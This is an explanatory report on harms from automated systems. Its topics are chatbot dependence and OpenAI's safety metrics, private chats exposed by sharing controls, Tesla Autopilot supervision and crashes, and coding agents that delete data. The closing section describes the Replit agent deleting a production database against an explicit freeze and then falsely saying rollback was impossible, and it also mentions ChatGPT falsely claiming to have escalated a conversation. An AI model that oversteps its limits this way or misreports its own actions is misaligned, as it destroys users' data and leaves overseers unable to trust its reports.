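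Reducing dependence can conflict with other kinds of safety. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that a more empathetic chatbot may be less likely to encourage harmful acts but more likely to become the centre of someone's emotional life. Ending the conversation abruptly is risky too. Morrin and colleagues compare a hard refusal to a therapist who walks out when the discussion gets difficult, and cite research on crisis lines, where sudden disconnections can interrupt a caller's recovery. Because that research concerns human helpers, it is a reason to test how chatbots end conversations but doesn't prove that refusals do harm.

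OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the model replies that it wants to add to what people offer, not replace them. The reply ends with a question that invites the user to keep talking.

### What OpenAI has changed

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions. In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would introduce parental controls and pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

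In October, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5 developed with help from more than 170 clinicians. The table shows its results on deliberately difficult conversations. An automated judge measured how often replies met OpenAI's standards, and clinicians separately compared the new version with GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Earlier GPT-5: met standards | October GPT-5: met standards | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
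|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' results show a smaller improvement than the automated scores. A 39% reduction means that for every 100 undesired replies from GPT-4o, the new model still gave about 61. The two measures have different baselines, and the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so the true improvement is uncertain. OpenAI also estimated that the new model was more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

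By May 2026, OpenAI had addressed one problem with separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

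OpenAI reported these gains without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe replies. The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a user like Brooks, who believed he was saving the world and had not threatened anyone, might not trigger one.

Newer models therefore appear considerably safer in conversations of the length that companies and researchers test. However, most of the evidence on ChatGPT comes from OpenAI, and Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more likely to publish results that make them look good.

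### How common is severe harm, and what causes it?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At about 800 million weekly users, these rates would mean roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

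These figures count signs of distress, not harm from ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been unwell anyway, and some may have received good advice. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. A rate of 0.07% is 70 people in 100,000. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would add about 100 false cases, more than the real ones. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve.

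News reports of individual cases describe severe harm but can't show how rare it is, because journalists don't write about people whose use stayed ordinary. Morrin and colleagues examined 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Some people believed they were on a spiritual mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, some thought the AI was sentient or godlike, and others fell in love with it. In several cases, ordinary practical use had gradually become compulsive.

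Clinicians also disagree about how much of the harm chatbots cause. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, a clinician named Sakata describes cases in which people already have a delusion and the chatbot reinforces it, much as two people can strengthen each other's false beliefs. Surveys link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but people may use chatbots more because they are already lonely or ill. Brooks had no psychiatric history, which suggests that people without a known illness can also be at risk, although he could have had an unnoticed vulnerability.

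Even if someone was already ill, the chatbot may have contributed. A person who was likely to develop a delusion anyway might have recovered sooner, or acted on it less, if the chatbot had questioned it. To separate the chatbot's effect from that of the illness, Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. They also suggest supervised, low-risk experiments in which people talk to more and less sycophantic versions of a chatbot, then report how certain they feel and whether they would consider evidence against their view. These experiments could show whether flattery hardens a belief in a single session. Researchers could not ethically continue them until someone became psychotic, so evidence about the most serious harm will have to come mainly from the donated transcripts and linked health records.

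## Private chats made public by sharing controls

People often tell a chatbot things they would tell very few people. In the summer of 2025, strangers could read many such conversations, first in a feed inside Meta's AI app and then as ChatGPT conversations in search engine results. The users had pressed a button to share a chat, and many of them seem to have misunderstood what it did. The chatbots' answers played no part in the exposure.

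### The Discover feed in Meta's AI app

Meta released its chatbot as a separate mobile app in late April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025). The app included "Discover", a public feed of people's conversations with the chatbot. About a week later, Fast Company Middle East's *Meta's AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen* warned, based on the app's design, that a question about an embarrassing rash could soon be visible to anyone scrolling the feed.

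New Meta AI chats were private by default, and users published one by pressing Share and then posting it. Graphic Online's *Meta AI searches made public*, a republished BBC report from June 2025, describes a pop-up shown before posting: "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone." The pop-up also included advice not to share personal or sensitive information. Posts appeared in the feed on the app and on Meta's website, where a stranger could use a username and profile picture to find the person's Instagram account. Users could later withdraw a post, and they could make their chats private in the settings.

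Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reports that some people seemed to think Meta AI's Share button saved a chat privately. The public posts included confessions, medical information and legal problems. A cybersecurity researcher found home addresses and details of court cases. The BBC found someone exploring whether to transition, and several people who had uploaded photographs of test questions and asked for the answers. These examples don't show what proportion of the posts were accidental.

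The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet privacy, blamed the app's design in *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures. It said the app had no clear icons or familiar cues to show that a chat was going public, and too little to slow people down. Meta contacted the foundation and briefly introduced a mandatory warning screen. By 3 July, Mozilla was asking Meta to make the warning permanent, use the phone's standard sharing menu, and tell people who had already posted how to delete their chats.

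The message in the BBC's report may have been this warning or an earlier one. If Meta added this warning only after the complaints began, many of the people who posted by accident may never have seen it.

### ChatGPT's "discoverable" checkbox

ChatGPT users had to take two steps before a chat could appear in a search engine. They first pressed Share, which opened a window for creating a link to the chat. They then had to tick a checkbox in that window, off by default, labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* quotes the accompanying explanation that ticking the box would allow chats "to be shown in web searches".

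If the user left the box empty, anyone who had the link could read the chat. CPO Magazine compares such a link to one for a Google Doc meant only for specific collaborators. If the user ticked the box, search engines could also list the page, so a stranger could find it without the link. Searching Google for the part of the address common to all shared chats brought up long lists of conversations. The pages didn't carry the user's name, but OpenAI did not appear to have filtered out identifying details typed into the chat.

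OpenAI had also recently changed its rules on indexing shared links. Windows Central compared archived copies of OpenAI's help page and found that, on 26 April 2025, OpenAI told users that shared links "are not indexed by search engines". Two days later, it told them they could "manually enable the link to be indexed". Someone who had learned the old rule, even by reading the help page carefully, could therefore be wrong about the new one.

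Users could take down a shared page by deleting the link in their settings or deleting the original conversation, but the chat could stay in search results for a while. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* adds that deleting the link did not remove copies that readers had already imported into their own chat history.

Fast Company found almost 4,500 of these conversations in Google's results. A researcher later collected nearly 100,000, as 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports. Many were harmless, but others discussed confidential contracts or included what appeared to be the text of non-disclosure agreements. According to Fast Company Middle East, one person described their sex life in detail and their unhappiness in a foreign country.

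OpenAI removed the checkbox after Fast Company's report. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, announced the removal on 31 July and called the feature a "short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations. He said it had introduced "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to" (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google*, 2025). OpenAI also began working to remove the chats from search results. The experiment had lasted about three months if it began when the help page changed.

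### Does a deliberate click show consent?

Both companies could point out that a chat became public only if the user took some action. Meta had promised at launch that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it". OpenAI's users had to choose a chat and then tick a box.

This defence has some force. Meta's message stated that posts were public, and OpenAI's checkbox mentioned web searches. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) says, in fairness to Meta, that its users had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer. People also write about illness and failing marriages on public forums every day, especially when they can leave out their names, as ChatGPT's users could, so an intimate chat in a public place isn't proof of a mistake. The owners of some of the 100,000 chats probably wanted others to read them.

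A click on a sharing control shows that the user meant to do something, but not what they thought they were doing. Suppose one user publishes a chat to help strangers with their tax returns, and another believes she is sending a chat about her divorce to her sister. If both press the same buttons, the company will record the same consent from both.

The way people used the controls suggests that many had the second kind of misunderstanding. Some of Meta's users asked for help with cheating, or discussed their gender, under a name and photograph that their friends would recognise, and it is hard to believe that all of them wanted an audience. The label "Share" is also ambiguous, because on a phone it usually opens a menu for choosing who will receive something. Windows Central suggests that some ChatGPT users had got used to ticking boxes without reading the text beside them. Penda's clinicians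 had a similar habit with pop-up warnings, which they could acknowledge without changing anything. OpenAI, which had designed the two steps, decided that they did not prevent enough accidents.

Rachel Tobac, who runs a US cybersecurity company, argued that a tool has "a huge user experience and security problem" when it doesn't work as its users expect. On this view, the tool's maker is responsible for finding out what people expect, even if its warning is accurate.

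A model evaluation can't find this problem, because it scores the model's replies to prompts and doesn't test the Share button. A chatbot that answered every question perfectly would have exposed the same chats. Wang and colleagues, who classify the Meta feed as a case of "limited visibility", note that safety benchmarks for AI agents don't vary what users were told either. An ordinary security test could also miss the problem. A tester who tried to break into other people's private chats would fail, and would correctly report that only chats with their owners' recorded permission were public.

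### Asking users who can read the chat

A simple usability test could have caught the misunderstanding. A researcher would give each participant an invented chat containing something private, such as a diagnosis or the name of an employer, and ask them to share it with one friend. The researcher would then ask who can now read the chat.

The researcher has to ask who can see the chat after participants have shared it, because asking earlier would make them read the labels more carefully than they would at home. Participants should answer in their own words, because a list that includes "anyone using Google" would suggest that answer. The researcher can then ask whether a stranger could find the chat and whether the friend could pass it on, and ask participants to make the chat private again.

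Tests of sharing controls should measure how many people underestimate the audience for their chats. Usage figures can't replace this measure and may be misleading. If a new label doubled the number of people who made their chats discoverable, a product team might count it as a success, even though the entire increase could come from people who misread the label.

A small test could still miss the problem if it counted only the people who made the mistake. Suppose 5% of people who share a chat tick the box, and 40% of those think only their friend can read it. Then 2% of people who share a chat make the mistake. A test with 50 participants has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including none of them. Yet if a million people shared a chat, 20,000 would expose one by accident. The researcher should therefore also ask participants who left the box empty what they think it does.

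The same method can compare labels. Half of the participants could see "Make this chat discoverable" and the other half "Let anyone find this chat on Google". If many more people in the second group described the audience correctly, the first label would be part of the problem. If both groups did badly, better wording would not be enough, and the company might have to move the option to a separate screen or, as OpenAI did, remove it.

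### Later exposures at xAI, Anthropic and Meta

Similar exposures have continued. In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI removed its checkbox, Fortune (2025) reviewed conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, that were available through Google. In one, Grok explained how to make a Class A drug.

In July 2026, a Reddit user found shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude by searching Google for the address they had in common. At least 200 appeared, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*. Claude's chats were private by default, but pressing Share created a link that opened the chat for anyone who had it. Anthropic said that it gave search engines no lists of chats and that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". Google said that website owners control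 whether search engines may list their pages. Both companies thought users might have posted the links publicly, where search engines could find them.

Conflicting instructions to search engines made this more likely. *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (Southern, 2026) reports that the shared pages carried one instruction not to open them and another, called "noindex", not to list them. A search engine has to open a page to read "noindex", so if Google obeyed the first instruction, it would miss the second and could still list an address it had found on another website. Few users could have guessed this from a label. The results disappeared soon after the Reddit post, and people can disable their old links in Claude's privacy settings.

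Meta exposed users' conversations again in October 2026, this time through Muse, an AI agent available in the United States and Canada. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how Claroc, a security company, found more than 6,800 shared conversations without guessing any links. The web server name in each link contained the conversation's title and a random code. When someone opened a link, their browser had to look up that name. Commercial archives record many such look-ups, so Claroc could find the conversations by searching an archive for Meta's domain. Most of the few hundred pages it opened were harmless, but others contained a loan application, an internal sales analysis for a chief executive, and a company's holiday schedule with employees' names. Claroc found no sign that anyone had misused the pages.

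The usability test alone would not have protected Muse's users. A person who answered "anyone with the link" would have understood the design but still been wrong about who could get the link. Someone also has to check that the audience described on the screen matches the people who can actually see the chat.

Claroc reported the problem to Meta on 8 October. Meta suspended sharing on 20 October, after a journalist asked about it. That day, none of 40 links that Claroc had opened earlier still worked. But the titles remain in the archives, and a title alone can reveal that a named business has applied for a loan.

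OpenAI still lets people share chats by link. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that the company doesn't intend search engines to list the pages, but users can't set an expiry date or limit a link to named people. Anyone with a link from a personal account can read the chat as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. Only members of the same workspace can open a link from a workplace account, but they may also see messages the user adds later. Someone used to personal links could easily add a remark about a colleague to a workplace chat that the colleague can already read.

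City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app* lists regulators among those who raised concerns about Meta's Discover feed, and the UK among the places where the issue arose. The documented product changes, though, followed pressure from journalists, campaigners and security researchers. Cornelißen notes that under European data protection law, if a public link shared by staff exposes personal data, such as the names in a holiday schedule, their organisation may also have to report the breach within 72 hours of learning about it. An employer can meet that deadline only if its staff realise that the chat was public.

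## Tesla Autopilot: asking drivers to supervise a system that usually works

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot have to watch the road for the whole journey, even though the car does most of the driving.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car behind slower traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Autopilot is Level 2, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver monitors the road, stays ready to take over at any moment and remains responsible.

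### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft decades before Autopilot. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. One of those tasks is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

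People are bad at supervising a system that usually works. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Skills also fade without practice, and an emergency usually demands more skill than normal operation. Someone who has not been controlling a process also doesn't know its current state, so plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone may have three seconds.

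Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most operator training. In a much later article that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems that later caused accidents and considers them still unresolved. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which people stopped supervising AI agents that were still performing as expected.

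The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to driving, because a road offers more to look at than a dial. But a simple calculation shows why better automation may not make a car safer. A hypothetical car needs its driver's help once every 5,000 miles, and the driver misses 1% of those moments, so it crashes once every 500,000 miles. An improved version needs help only once every 50,000 miles, but its driver has seen it work for months and now misses 10% of those moments, so the crash rate is the same. If the driver missed 30%, the improved car would crash three times as often as the old one. It would be safer regardless of the driver's attention only if it needed help less than once every 500,000 miles.

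### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was using Autopilot on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across his path. His Model S hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

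The NTSB calculated that the driver had about ten seconds to react. He neither braked nor steered. His last action, nearly two minutes earlier, had been to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit.

The car didn't brake either, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise traffic crossing its path. This was normal at the time. After the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing in front of it. NHTSA found no defect in the Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. A driver who had often watched the car slow behind other vehicles could easily have assumed it would stop for a truck.

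Autopilot checked for the driver's hands by measuring torque (turning force) on the steering wheel. The weight of a hand was enough to register. Above 45 mph, the car showed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" after one to five minutes without detecting hands, depending on conditions. If the driver didn't respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder one, then showed a final message. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. At or below 45 mph, it gave no hands-off warning except on some curves. Touching the wheel at any stage reset the sequence.

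Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the driver's 41-minute trip. The car detected his hands on the wheel seven times for a total of 25 seconds, an average of less than four seconds each time, and once went nearly six minutes without detecting them. The message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times. He always touched the wheel before the second, louder chime, so by the system's measure every warning worked.

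The NTSB also examined where he was using Autopilot. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for highways with entry and exit ramps, and drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Neither road he used that afternoon fit this description, and one was a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classified that road as unsuitable but only capped the speed at 5 mph above the limit. On the highway where he died, it would have allowed up to 90 mph.

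The car enforced some conditions for using Autopilot, such as a fastened seat belt, but others appeared only in the manual. The NTSB pointed out that the car could already identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, and recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

Investigators found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to over-reliance on automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for so long and use the system on roads it wasn't meant for. Investigators couldn't establish what he was doing instead of watching the road. Nothing suggests that he saw the truck and trusted the car anyway, so this was over-reliance but not clearly automation bias.

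### Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road

The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for attention because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Bainbridge had noticed the same weakness in the much older practice of making plant operators write down readings so that they would pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

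A camera can monitor a driver's attention more directly than a sensor that detects hands on the wheel. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had a camera on the steering column that used infrared light to track the driver's head. Such a camera can catch a driver who rests a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, but it can't tell whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. It also doesn't work if the driver covers it.

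The timing of warnings matters as much as the sensor. In September 2016, Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning. Above 45 mph on suitable roads, the limit became two minutes, or three behind another car. Tesla also made Autosteer unavailable after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. A United Nations regulation for Europe, due to take effect in 2018, was much stricter, with a first warning after 15 seconds and deactivation after a minute.

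There is less evidence on whether any of this makes drivers more attentive. When the NTSB published its report, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute was filming drivers and the road ahead in Level 2 cars from five manufacturers, and Volvo was starting a similar study in Sweden. Such studies can show where people look on ordinary trips, which a test track can't, although volunteers may behave better on camera. To isolate the effect of a warning or lockout, researchers would also have to compare where drivers look in cars that differ only in that feature.

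### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a new investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. By June 2022, it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs and had expanded the investigation to 830,000 vehicles (Fortune, 2022).

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive, or Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully engaged. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

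For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and ten seconds or more in 19 of those. In 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked only in the last second. One fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled the Williston crash. A Tesla at highway speed struck a tractor-trailer turning across its path.

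NHTSA notes that these drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for driver engagement, which is strong evidence that the check didn't ensure attention. But a review of crashes, like news reports of harm from chatbots, can't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't compare these drivers with unaided drivers, who get distracted too.

The review also found 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. The car then drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these cases in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed within five seconds.

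When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested allowed the adjustment and then resumed lane-keeping automatically. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system available in so many conditions.

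### What the name suggests

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", saying that it suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. It noted that other manufacturers tend to use words such as "assist" or "team". In its closing summary, NHTSA called the mismatch between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do a "critical safety gap" that led to foreseeable misuse.

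The name plausibly contributes to this gap, but NHTSA did not measure its effect separately. An aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision, but pilots train for that work, while a driver may know the word only from films. Researchers could compare names the same way as labels on a sharing button, by asking people whether they could safely read a message while using the system. Months of uneventful driving may do more than the name to convince a driver that the car can manage alone.

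Tesla's more capable system, sold as "Full Self-Driving", still requires a driver to supervise it. Buyers have sued over what they call false promises about self-driving. In August 2026, Tesla asked an appeals court to stop them from suing as a class, arguing that there was no proof they had all seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Tesla has also avoided a halt to its California sales over how it marketed Autopilot, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

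### The December 2023 recall

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles on 12 December 2023, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But Electrek (2024) reported that the company did not agree with NHTSA's findings on driver monitoring. Tesla delivered the fix as a software update, so owners did not need to visit a garage.

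NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes Tesla's changes to Autopilot. Tesla made the warnings larger on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and tightened the checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway. It added an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With this option, turning the wheel cancelled cruise control as well as Autosteer. Tesla also introduced a one-week suspension for drivers after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera was available. Each disengagement followed three "strikes" for inattention, so a driver needed at least nine strikes to lose Autopilot for a week.

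None of these changes confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, which the NTSB had recommended six years earlier.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the recall had worked. Twenty updated cars had already crashed in ways similar to the earlier cases. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update. The single-pull option was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

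Even a very effective remedy would leave some crashes among two million cars, so twenty crashes don't show that this one failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would let the agency compare crash rates before and after it, though traffic, weather and other software changes could also affect those rates. NHTSA also asked for the number of warnings, strikes and suspensions, and whether Tesla had tested the changes with human participants.

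By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received the update, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This rate measures only installation. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion about the remedy.

### Tesla's case and its crash statistics

Tesla holds that the driver is responsible. The manual, the warnings and the Level 2 classification support this in principle, and a driver who looks away for minutes at a time is ignoring instructions. But the Williston investigation shows that relying on instructions alone is weak, since the car let the driver break two of them for most of the trip.

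Tesla also publishes crash rates for driving with and without its Autopilot technology. According to NHTSA, these are usually given as miles driven per crash in which an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device went off. The figures may be accurate but still mislead people who compare them with ordinary driving.

One difficulty is that crash rates can be based on different definitions of a crash. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. If ordinary drivers had a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, they would have one with an airbag deployment about every 2.8 million miles (500,000 ÷ 0.18). Comparing one car's airbag crashes with the average car's police-reported crashes would therefore make the first car look more than five times as safe, even if the two were equally safe.

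Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids that mistake but doesn't account for the different roads they are driven on. In a hypothetical example, Teslas crash once per million miles in towns and once per four million on highways, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on highways, Autopilot will average about 3.1 million miles per crash and manual driving about 1.3 million, so Autopilot will appear more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

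The count may be incomplete because a damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can stop a car from reporting a crash to Tesla. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about from its cars' data.

Raw comparisons can be unfair to Tesla too. Tesla gets automatic reports of crashes, while most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned learn about them mainly from customer claims, so Tesla's cars could look more dangerous by comparison. NHTSA says this is why it also studied the circumstances of crashes. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that all manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with these systems in a standard format. The evidence shows that some drivers over-rely on Autopilot, but without comparable figures it doesn't show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall.

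### The Florida jury verdict

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered both the driver's and Tesla's responsibility for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

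Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says the jury decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot helped enable McGee's inattention. McGee had already settled with the victims' side.

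In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. After the case moved to a federal appeals court, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court on 9 July to cancel the award, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网科技, 2026). They argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to restrict manufacturers' liability for driver assistance had stalled in March.

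The verdict is one jury's judgement about one crash and doesn't show that Autopilot causes crashes in general. But if it stands, manufacturers will have a financial reason to plan for inattentive drivers, even when the manual tells drivers to pay attention. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits over Tesla's driver assistance.

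### Regulation in 2026

NHTSA has closed some of its Tesla investigations and expanded others. In July 2026, it ended an inquiry into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 cars after complaints fell sharply following software updates, according to the OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). The agency had no reports of crashes or injuries from the problem. But it said in its closing document that ending the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists.

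The larger investigations concern Full Self-Driving. NHTSA opened one in October 2025, covering 2.9 million vehicles, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026, it moved another to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) lists poor visibility and the adequacy of driver warnings among the regulator's concerns.

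A June 2026 crash in Texas shows how hard it can be at first to assign responsibility. A Tesla hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. The NTSB later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The finding explains why the automation was not controlling the car's speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal.

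## AI agents that delete data: permissions, approvals and undo

Someone who hands a task to an AI agent may learn of a mistake only after the agent has deleted their data, whereas a Tesla driver who looks up in time can still brake. Coding agents run commands, edit files and change databases, sometimes for hours without human involvement. Wang and colleagues found that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the model. In three accidents in 2025 and 2026, a coding agent deleted something a business was using.

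### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the project, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

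Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period when nobody may change the code or the live system. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes the instruction to the agent, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran a database command anyway, apparently after some queries returned no results.

Nothing in the software stopped the agent. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for development and live data, so an agent that could change test records could also change real ones, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

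When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted the deletion and wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). It also told him, falsely, that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked.

SaaStr described the agent's messages as an attempt to conceal the deletion. The agent may have given the false answer about rollback simply because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes.

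The agent also wrote that it had deleted the data because it panicked, but its replies are weak evidence of the cause. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, as it does any other reply, and the explanation may be no more accurate than ChatGPT's claim to have escalated Allan Brooks's conversation. Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable.

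### Instructions and permissions

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. A model's actions depend on such an instruction and on everything else in its context, including the error it is working on. Repeating the instruction eleven times may make a forbidden action less likely but can't prevent it with certainty.

A permission is a limit that other software enforces. When the agent sends a command, the database checks whether the agent's account is allowed to run it. If Lemkin's agent had used an account that could only read live data, the same command would have returned an error instead of deleting the records.

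Software teams usually apply such limits by keeping two databases. Developers experiment on the development database, which holds test data, while customers use the production database. A mistake in development then destroys only test records and might take an afternoon to fix.

Masad announced this separation within days. Replit also made it easier to restore earlier versions, gave the agent access to its documentation, and promised a mode for planning with the agent without changing code. Replit later released this as Plan Mode, according to an announcement listed by PulseAugur. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

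Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the production database. The agent can usually investigate faults using a read-only copy of the live data. Changes to the database's structure, such as removing a column, still reach production when the user publishes the app. Before that happens, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval.

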